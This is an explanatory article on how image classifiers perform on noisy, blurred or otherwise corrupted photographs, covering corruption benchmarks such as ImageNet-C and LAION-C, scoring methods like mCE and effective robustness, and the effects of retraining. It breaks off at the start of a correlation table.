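# Image classifiers on noisy inputs outside their training distribution, and the effects of retraining on such inputs

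## Training images, deployment images and corrupted images

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and gives a score to each label in a fixed list. Developers train it on a large set of correctly labelled photographs (the training set) and usually report its accuracy on other photographs from the same source. People then use it on images from elsewhere, such as photographs taken by a phone in a dim room, by a traffic camera with a worn lens, or by a blind person who wants to know what is in front of them. Many of those images are noisy, blurred or badly exposed, and the classifier's accuracy on them can be far below the reported figure. Developers often respond by adding damaged images to the training set and retraining the classifier. That can help, but the new mix of training images may be no closer to the mix of images the classifier receives in use.

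### From pixels to a label

A digital greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three such grids. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with 2×2 greyscale images and the labels cat, chicken and dog. Each label has four weights, one for each pixel, and a constant. The program scores a label by multiplying each pixel's value by the label's weight for that pixel, then adding up the results and the constant. The classifier therefore has 12 weights and 3 constants, and it predicts the label with the highest score.

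The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, chicken and dog become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The order stays the same, so the prediction is still cat, but the largest number is now used as a measure of confidence.

Modern classifiers process an image through many layers before they compute the label scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, split a classifier into a network that reduces the image to a list of features (768 numbers in one common model) and a final layer that computes the label scores from them. They also describe how, in practice, the system accepts a prediction automatically when the confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise, so a confident error goes through unnoticed. The softmax numbers add up to 1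 across the listed labels whatever the image shows, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these" unless the developer adds a label for it.

Training uses a loss to measure how bad a prediction is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the number softmax gives the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.42 if the image really shows a cat and 2.3 if it shows a dog. The training program computes the average loss over a small batch of images, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Each step raises the score of the correct label and lowers the other scores, with larger changes the further the prediction was from the truth.

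Training reduces the average loss over the training set over a whole run, and every image counts equally in that average. A kind of image that makes up one in a thousand of the training set therefore has little influence on the weights. If a kind is absent, the classifier's accuracy on it depends on how much of what it learned from other images still applies.

### Every error rate belongs to a distribution

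The textbook distinguishes the error rate on a finite test set from the error rate over the whole population that the test set represents. The first estimates the second more closely as the test set grows, and about 10,000 images are enough to estimate the population error rate to within one percentage point with roughly 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to the population that supplied the test images, so a test set of sharp daylight photographs does not measure the error rate on photographs taken at night, however many images it contains.

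A classifier's error rate therefore depends on the mix of images it is averaged over. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) covers 25 versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it against written labels. Their accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on photographs by blind and low-vision people than on images from the web. Those models are now old, but large differences of this sort still occur. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ran 44 classifiers on physical re-photographs of a fixed set of images. They sorted the camera and lighting conditions by the classifiers' mean accuracy, from "mild" conditions (40% or more) to "extreme" ones (below 20%).

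The training distribution is the mix of images from which the training set came, and the deployment distribution is the mix that the classifier receives in use. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari (2023) collected 8,900 photographs by blind people who wanted to learn what their pictures showed, as a sample of one deployment distribution. They meant the dataset as a test for classifiers trained for the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs that differ rather a lot from those blind people took.

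An off-distribution input is an image of a kind that is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. The same blurred photograph can therefore be off-distribution for one classifier and not for another. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of images scraped from the web, for common kinds of noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage, and easily found examples. Images with these corruptions are off-distribution for a classifier trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but not for one trained on the web at large.

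The difference between the two distributions can take several forms. The one that fits corrupted images best is covariate shift, an idea that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to Shimodaira in 2000. Under covariate shift the images change, but the correct label for a given image does not. With x for the image and y for the label:

p_train(y | x) = p_deploy(y | x), while p_train(x) ≠ p_deploy(x)

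The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to recognize cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons of them. Two other shifts are easy to confuse with this one. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change. For example, a developer might train on equal numbers of images of 1,000 objects, some of which are much more common in use. In concept shift, the meanings of the labels change, as when people in different parts of the United States use the names for soft drinks differently.

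Some assumption like covariate shift is necessary, because no training method could prepare a classifier for the labels "cat" and "dog" swapping while the images stayed the same. Under covariate shift, each image keeps its correct label, but the classifier may still get it wrong. The standard correction multiplies the loss on each training image by p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), which gives more weight to images that are more common in deployment than in training. The correction fails for kinds of images that never appear in training, where the denominator is zero, so someone has to add such images to the training set.

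### Four kinds of input

A result about one kind of input is easy to mistake for a result about another, so it helps to keep four kinds apart.

An ordinary photograph resembles those in the training set. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a sharp daylight picture of a dog from the web is a good example.

Natural conditions or the camera can change a photograph before it is saved as a file. A high ISO setting (the sensor's sensitivity to light) can add noise, a slow shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wide aperture leaves much of the scene out of focus. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) produced such changes on purpose in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. In a room with no outside light, they displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and took 202,000 pictures of them, with the lamps on and off and with dozens of combinations of camera settings. *Adaptive Camera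 Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) adds 192,000 pictures of objects that give off no light of their own, taken under six lighting options. A natural shift is a change in the test images that comes from collecting new, unaltered photographs. These studio collections separate the effect of light and camera from any change of subject, but they don't show how often each setting occurs in ordinary use.

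A program can also damage an existing image file, for example by adding random noise to every pixel of an ImageNet photograph. This is a synthetic shift, and ImageNet-C, a widely used test of corrupted images, is made this way. The method takes little effort, the strength of the damage is known exactly, and the original label normally still applies. Baek and colleagues object that such programs work on finished digital images, whereas light and the sensor determine what information gets into the file. Wei and colleagues treat changes made by a program and changes made by rephotographing an image as separate tests. Starting from the same 1,000 photographs, they used 18 conditions made by a program, 54 made by photographing a screen and 162 made by photographing prints.

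Finally, some images contain no recognisable object. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) uses 39,181 photographs that blind people sent to an app to get descriptions. Its labels record blur, darkness and obstructions such as a finger over the lens, and also whether a sighted person could recognise the content well enough to describe it. If the finger covers everything, none of the classifier's object labels is correct, but it still returns one. Damage to a photograph can also make the object unrecognisable. Baek and colleagues note that some of their pictures lost the visual features needed to identify the object, and in such cases it makes little sense to say that the corruption "leaves the label unchanged".

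### What noise does to a pixel

A corruption is damage to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that normally leaves the correct label unchanged. Noise is the simplest to describe because it acts on each pixel separately.

Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the value changes by less than 0.1 about two times in three, and by more than 0.2 about one time in twenty. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) associate Gaussian noise with low light.

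Uniform noise adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel, with every value in that range equally likely. With w = 0.1, a pixel of value 0.5 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6. Uniform noise is used mostly in experiments, although rounding pixel values to whole levels produces a faint version of it.

Salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixel values rather than adding to them. Each pixel becomes pure black or pure white with probability p and otherwise stays the same. At p = 10%, about 10% of pixels lose all trace of their original values. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a colour version called impulse noise, which bit errors in storage or transmission can cause.

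When added noise takes a pixel below 0 or above 1, the program clips it, meaning it sets the pixel to the nearest limit. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reduced the contrast of their images to 30% before adding uniform noise between −w and w. This put every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65, so no clipping occurs up to w = 0.35. The program clipped 17.2% of pixels at w = 0.6 and 44.4% at w = 0.9. Since a clipped pixel is black or white, very strong uniform noise starts to look like salt-and-pepper noise. The same w has a different effect on images whose contrast hasn't been reduced, so noise strengths from two studies are comparable only if both prepared their images and added the noise in the same way.

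An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone computes to make a particular classifier fail. It is the worst case within a size limit, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world.

### The share of corrupted images

Those real-world frequencies connect a test score to performance in use. Let the deployment share, π, be the fraction of images met in use that are corrupted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, uncorrupted test images that the classifier labels correctly, corrupted accuracy is the same for corrupted test images, and each error rate is 1 minus the accuracy. Leaving aside images with nothing recognisable in them:

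deployment error = (1 − π) × clean error + π × corrupted error

Suppose that classifier A has an error rate of 8% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones, and that 5% of deployment images are corrupted. Out of 1,000 images, A misclassifies 76 of the 950 clean ones and 25 of the 50 corrupted ones, so its deployment error is 10.1%. The corrupted images account for about a quarter of the errors. Classifier B is slightly worse on clean images (10% error) and much better on corrupted ones (30%).

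| Deployment share π | Deployment error of A | Deployment error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

Classifier A is the better choice when π is below about 9%, and B is better above that, so choosing between them requires an estimate of π. A random sample of images from actual use is enough for a rough estimate. If 20 out of 400 are corrupted, π is about 5%, give or take about two percentage points.

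The error rate on corrupted images is harder to determine. The formula is exact only if this rate is an average over the corruptions that occur in deployment, at the same strengths and in the same proportions. An error rate measured on other corruptions is an approximation and may be a poor one.

The training share, λ, is the fraction of training images that are corrupted. The developer chooses λ, while π depends on where and how people use the classifier. The average training loss splits in the same way as the deployment error, with λ in place of π, so λ sets how much weight training gives to corrupted images. A representative training set has the same mix of images and labels as the deployment distribution. This requires the kinds of corruption and the proportions of the labels to match, in addition to λ being equal to π.

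Anyone judging a classifier, or deciding whether to retrain it, needs to know how it behaves on each kind of input, which of its errors matter, and what retraining would change, both on corrupted images and on all others.

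## Measuring accuracy on corrupted images

Researchers usually measure accuracy on corrupted images by using a program to damage the images in a labelled test set, then counting how many the classifier still labels correctly. This method takes little work and is easy to repeat, but the score depends on the choice of corruptions, their strength, and whether the classifier was trained on them.

### The procedure

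An evaluator first records the classifier's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on undamaged, labelled photographs that it never saw in training. The evaluator then chooses some types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur and JPEG compression, and three to five strengths of each, known as severities. After applying every type at every severity to the same photographs, the evaluator runs the classifier on each damaged copy and compares its predictions with the original labels. This gives a grid of accuracies with one row per corruption and one column per severity. The evaluator should report the whole grid before averaging, because readers can't recover the separate accuracies from an average.

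Classifiers are comparable only if they all receive the same corrupted images. Noise and fog are generated with random numbers, so Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, gave each test item a fixed random seed. They tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the test program corrupts the original image before the model's own preprocessing, so the corruption doesn't depend on how a model rescales its input.

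Each corrupted image has a clean original, so researchers can count changes in both directions. On one set of questions, at the highest severity, the models that Saxena and colleagues tested went from right to wrong in 6.3% of cases and from wrong to right in 1.8%. Accuracy fell by the difference, about 4.5 percentage points, which understates how many answers the corruption changed.

The test set also has to be large enough. Li and colleagues used 4,368 photographs so that a difference of three points between two models would be statistically significant. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred only 100 images and found that two compact vision-language models each lost three points, or three images. Erol had also picked images that both models got right when they were sharp, so accuracy could not rise. The result is therefore very weak evidence of which model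 copes better with blur.

### ImageNet-C and its two scores

ImageNet-C is the best-known test of classifiers on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. Three of the corruptions are types of noise (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, and shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light particles) and four are types of blur (defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass). The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital ones are changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noise tests also include a little compression.

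Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) is then

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

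A classifier can get a low mCE just by being good at classifying images in general. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The table shows the calculation for four of them for ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Its error rate on clean images is 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 error rates are approximate because they are derived from rounded scores.

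| Corruption | AlexNet, mean error | ResNet-50, mean error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80 | 104 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57 | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 47% | 77 | 132 |

The two scores rank ResNet-50 and AlexNet differently on JPEG compression. ResNet-50 misclassifies fewer compressed images than AlexNet, so its CE is below 100. But compression adds about 23 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate and only 17 to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's relative CE is well above 100. ResNet-50 is the better choice of the two for classifying compressed images. The relative score matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design loses less accuracy than an old one when images are corrupted.

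Neither score is an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error over the 75 corrupted sets is about 61%. The formula for deployment error uses error rates weighted by how often each corruption occurs in use, whereas mCE gives all 15 types equal weight. Both scores also depend on the baseline model, AlexNet. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error so little that SqueezeNet, a small network, got a relative CE of 229 on it, which pulls up SqueezeNet's average. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline would do, and Saxena and colleagues used the weakest of their own models instead. Two mCE figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same corruptions and the same baseline.

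The best-known result from ImageNet-C is now out of date. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Some networks in between had a higher relative mCE, such as VGG-11 at 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks were more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate on all images, while the accuracy lost to corruption had hardly changed.

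Their own results included exceptions. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. Accuracy has since risen. ResNet-50 labels about 39% of ImageNet-C images correctly, and by 2025 Li and colleagues had collected 40 models that reached at least 60%.

### Familiar corruptions

A classifier can score higher on ImageNet-C because it handles unfamiliar corruption well or because it saw similar corruption in training. In 2019 it was reasonable to assume the first, since the networks had trained only on ImageNet. Many later models trained on web collections such as LAION-400M, in which Li and colleagues found the same kinds of corruption. They argue that models such as CLIP may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because their training images are more like the test images, rather than because they can generalise.

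Finding blurred photographs in a web collection proves that it contains some, but doesn't show how common they are or how much training on them raised a classifier's score. Measuring that effect would require comparing two classifiers, one trained on the full collection and the other on the collection without its corrupted images.

Training a classifier on the same corruptions used to test it may not be a problem if it will also encounter them in use. For example, if a classifier has learned from thousands of blurred photographs and will receive more of them, its accuracy on blurred test images is still the relevant measure. However, a high score on 15 corruptions it has trained on is not reliable evidence of its accuracy on a sixteenth that nobody has tested.

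### LAION-C

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test models on damage that is rare even on the web. They designed six artificial distortions, each with five levels:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of a similar average colour.
- Glitched moves rectangular regions sideways and shifts the colour channels against each other.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short line segments in the local average colour.
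- Geometric Shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

At the highest level, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. The researchers set the levels so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer (a common type of image network) could do no better than guess at the highest level. To make the test feasible for people, they used 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and bottle, following Geirhos and colleagues' earlier comparison of people and networks. With 16 categories, a random guess is right about 6% of the time. Each category has 273 photographs, and the full set has just over 131,000 distorted images.

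The most direct evidence that LAION-C images are unusual is their FID, a measure of the distance between two collections of images. The researchers used CLIP to turn each image into a list of features. FID compares the averages of these features and how the features vary together, and it is zero if both match. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from ordinary web images, although no particular FID marks the point at which images become off-distribution. The researchers also cite the low accuracy of models on LAION-C as evidence of its novelty, but this evidence is weaker because a familiar corruption can be just as hard if it removes enough of the picture.

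Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on the test, plus the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. They also tested 19 people in a darkened cabin. Each person saw 600 images, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. The last column shows the highest published model score for each distortion, so it doesn't represent any single model.

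| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best models and the best people score about the same on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and the models are far ahead on the other three distortions. The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all six, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with a modern training recipe, averaged 19.9%, though its accuracy on clean images was 81.2%. The "best person" is the best of about six people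 for each distortion, so a larger group would probably have raised the best-person scores somewhat.

These results suggest that accuracy on distorted images doesn't depend only on training with the same distortions. Models trained on huge datasets did much better than the older networks on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. The models' ranking was also similar in part to their ranking on ImageNet-C. Among the 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two tests was 0.66, which means that about five out of six pairs of models were in the same order on both.

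High accuracy doesn't mean that the models recognise objects as people do. To check this, the researchers computed error consistency, which measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong. If p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share to expect by chance given their accuracies, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose that a person and a model each label 60% of the images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 36% of the images and both wrong on 16%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. If they are both right or both wrong on 70% of the images, κ is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For models and people on LAION-C, κ stayed below about 0.45.

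One likely reason for the high scores is that the models use the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, some water may still be visible between them, and a model can guess "boat" from that. The answer counts as correct, but the same classifier could fail on a boat in a car park. Li and colleagues call the overall result reassuring, but they name background cues as a probable cause of some of the high scores. The result is reassuring only for images that show objects against their usual backgrounds.

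Many models did badly, so the researchers also checked whether the distorted images still held enough information to identify the object. They took a large vision transformer pretrained on web images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
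| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary images | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Retraining raised accuracy at the strongest level of Vertical Lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the corrupted images still contained enough information to classify most of them. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but the test used 16 broad categories, which are easy to tell apart. A test with 1,000 labels might have shown a larger drop.

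Li and colleagues don't offer retraining on LAION-C as a remedy, and they ask others not to train on it except for analysis. They think the retrained model probably relies on features that people wouldn't use, and once a model has trained on the six distortions, its score no longer measures how well it handles new ones. Cameras also don't produce these distortions, so accuracy on LAION-C can't replace corrupted accuracy in the formula for deployment error.

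### Tests from 2026

More recent tests have returned to realistic corruptions, using newer kinds of model. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models, general-purpose networks that turn an image into features for other programs to use. They built one classifier on CLIP and another on Meta's DINOv2, adding one layer to each and training it to give labels. Both foundation models are several years old. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, averaged over five evenly spaced strengths of each corruption.

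| Corruption | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

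The losses are small beside those of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but the corruption strengths differ, so the two sets of figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better models. The comparison between columns is more reliable. Frost lowered the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy by 3.0 points on ImageNet and 9.1 on food. Each of these corruptions lowered its accuracy more on food, even though its clean accuracy was higher there. A developer who needs to recognise dishes, skin conditions or road signs should therefore test on corrupted images of those things rather than rely on ImageNet figures.

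Liu and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no labels. They compute the features for several damaged versions of an image and find the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. A radius of 0 means the damage has no effect on the features, and the maximum is 1. For JPEG compression of ImageNet images, the average radius was 0.084 for one CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. The measure could help someone with many unlabelled images from actual use, although they would first need some labelled ones to fit the line.

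Saxena and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests on vision-language models. They applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. They used 42 of the alterations at low, medium and high severity, and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, at a single setting. Their main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The models answered questions about images rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the figures don't transfer directly to image classifiers.

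The main finding is that harm doesn't rise steadily with severity. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while high-severity darkening lowered it by 1.6. High-severity JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than one point for two of the four model families. The worst setting was a strong enlargement of the image by interpolation, which lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points.

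Glass blur reduced accuracy less at high severity than at low severity in all four model families. In the InternVL family, accuracy fell by 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels and smooths the result. In this test, only the smoothing increased with severity, so it may have partly hidden the scrambling at the stronger settings.

Saxena and colleagues found at least one such reversal, where a step up in severity reduced the harm, in 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions that require more reasoning. These rates probably overstate the problem. The test used 869 questions from MMBench, so a single answer is worth 0.12 points, and in about 80% of the low-severity results accuracy fell by one point or less. Many of the reversals must be differences of a few answers. The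 glass blur result is much more reliable, because the differences are larger and appear in every family.

MMMU-Pro has another weakness as a test of corruption, which the researchers measured by removing the images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. If a model can answer many questions without the images, corrupting them can't lower its accuracy much, so a small drop isn't evidence of robustness. Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smaller models, even scored slightly higher on average with corrupted images than with clean ones on MMMU-Pro. Any test that combines images with text needs a control run without the images.

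*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* includes the same control in a test of GLM-5.3 and also addresses another source of error. A researcher who tries many severities and reports the most damaging one tends to exaggerate the harm, because that severity looked worst partly by chance. To avoid this, the researchers used one group of questions to choose two severe settings and then measured the effect on 1,550 others.

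### How the measurement goes wrong

An average over corruption types can hide very low accuracy on one of them. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports accuracy by type for a version of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, that discards some image information to run faster. The corruptions come from an extension of ImageNet-C, all at severity 5. Accuracy was 66.4% with brownish noise, which is coarse-grained, and 18.7% with a pattern called inverse sparkles. The mean over six of the corruptions is about 47%, which is a poor guide to either. If the deployment images mostly have one type of corruption, only the accuracy for that type is useful.

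Hendrycks and Dietterich tried cleaning images with a noise-removal program before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the program blurred fine detail in images with other kinds of damage, which outweighed the gain on noise. A test on noisy images alone would have shown an improvement. The worst cell of the grid is therefore worth reporting alongside the average, as is the number of cells where accuracy falls by more than a fixed amount.

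Scores also mislead when the developer trained the classifier on the corruptions in the test. In the LAION-C experiment, retraining raised accuracy on Stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, but that gain is not evidence that the classifier handles any other distortion better. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and to state clearly if they do. They supply four more (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation) for use during development, so that researchers don't have to tune their methods on the test itself.

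If the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are already in the training set, the classifier can be tested on other collections instead. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on two of these as well as on ImageNet-C. One adds ten new corruptions, and the other adds twelve that imitate real-world effects by accounting for the three-dimensional scene. Corruptions with different names can still be similar. Training on Gaussian noise, for example, does much to prepare a classifier for speckle noise, so a table of results by type should mark the corruptions that resemble something in the training set.

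Severity levels such as "severity 3" have no fixed meaning. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes one way to set them before testing any model. The researchers compared clean and corrupted versions of 500 images per dataset and adjusted each corruption until the difference fell within a chosen range. One of their measures was PSNR, which depends on the average squared change in pixel values. Their PSNR targets correspond to a typical change of about 0.06 at severity 1 and 0.20 to 0.25 at severity 5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even then, severity 5 was often harsher for the new corruptions than for those taken from ImageNet-C, so levels are comparable within a corruption type but only loosely between types.

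At the highest severity, corruption can remove the object from the image, and the test then counts an error that no classifier could reliably avoid. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C for this reason. In *SnapBench* (2026), a test of searching with phone pictures, people looked at 750 images at the highest severity and marked whether they could still identify the target. They could identify it in 95% of the images altered by compression, motion blur or rotation, but in only 10% of those altered by low light, heavy shrinking, cropping, watermarks or mosaic blocks. Unidentifiable images accounted for 89% of the loss in search accuracy in this second group.

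Any developer can run a check like this by showing a few dozen images from each cell of the grid to people who don't know the answers, then reporting separately the cells in which they mostly fail. The check is an imperfect filter. When shapes covered the object in LAION-C images, the best models labelled twice as many correctly as the best people did, so those images still held usable information, some of it perhaps in the background. In cells where people fail and a classifier succeeds, it is worth finding out what information the classifier is using before counting the result in its favour.

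## Checking whether corruption scores predict accuracy on real photographs

Users of a classifier want to know how accurate it will be on photographs degraded by dim light, camera shake or a dirty lens. A corruption score is only a proxy for this accuracy. Corruption tests usually apply one artificial corruption at a time, but a photograph taken at night may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Bad photographs also tend to differ from good ones in subject and framing. Researchers therefore have to check corruption scores against accuracy on real photographs.

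Most of these checks test whether classifiers with higher corruption scores are also more accurate on real photographs. If they are, the score helps in choosing between classifiers. But it doesn't give the error rate on real photographs, which the formula for deployment error requires, because two tests can rank classifiers identically even when one is much harder.

### Effective and relative robustness

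A classifier that is better at recognising objects in general will usually do better on both corrupted images and real photographs. The two scores would therefore rise together even if coping with artificial noise were unrelated to coping with real conditions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to remove this effect.

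Taori and colleagues start with two imaginary models. One drops 5 points, from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one. The other drops 14 points, from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but they want to call the 80% model more robust because it loses much less accuracy.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other is too crude, since the usual loss varies with clean accuracy. They therefore estimate what a typical model with a given clean accuracy would score on the shifted images. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) for the typical shifted accuracy of models whose standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is

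ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To find β, the researchers take models trained only on ImageNet with no special method for robustness. They convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), then plot the results and fit a straight line. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so on this scale an increase from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as one from 50% to 55%.

Suppose the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 66% for models with 80% clean accuracy, and 79% for models with 90%. The 80% model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 66 = +9 points, and the 90% model has 76 − 79 = −3 points.

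Positive effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, because a training method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a model f′ trained with some method to the same model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

One of their own networks, a ResNet-50 trained on images with defocus blur, shows why both are necessary. Its effective robustness on new photographs was +1.3 points, but its clean accuracy was only 31.9%, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In another test, on video frames, ResNet-50s trained on adversarial perturbations averaged +4.3 points in effective robustness and −8.5 in relative robustness.

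Effective robustness, like relative corruption error, is useful for research but is the wrong score for choosing a classifier. In the two-model example, the 90% model labels more images correctly on both test sets, so it is the better choice for any mix of those images, even though its ρ is negative.

### The comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted the line to the 78 standard models. The others included models trained with robustness methods or on more data. The conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, most at five severities, and several collections of unaltered images.

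Their main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set that three of them had made earlier with Rebecca Roelofs by repeating the procedure used to collect ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on it than on the original test set. Among the standard models, clean accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Their other test sets included ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes, and single frames from two sets of videos.

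The researchers then left out the standard models and compared the remaining models' robustness to corruptions with their effective robustness on each natural shift. The table gives the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
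|---|---|
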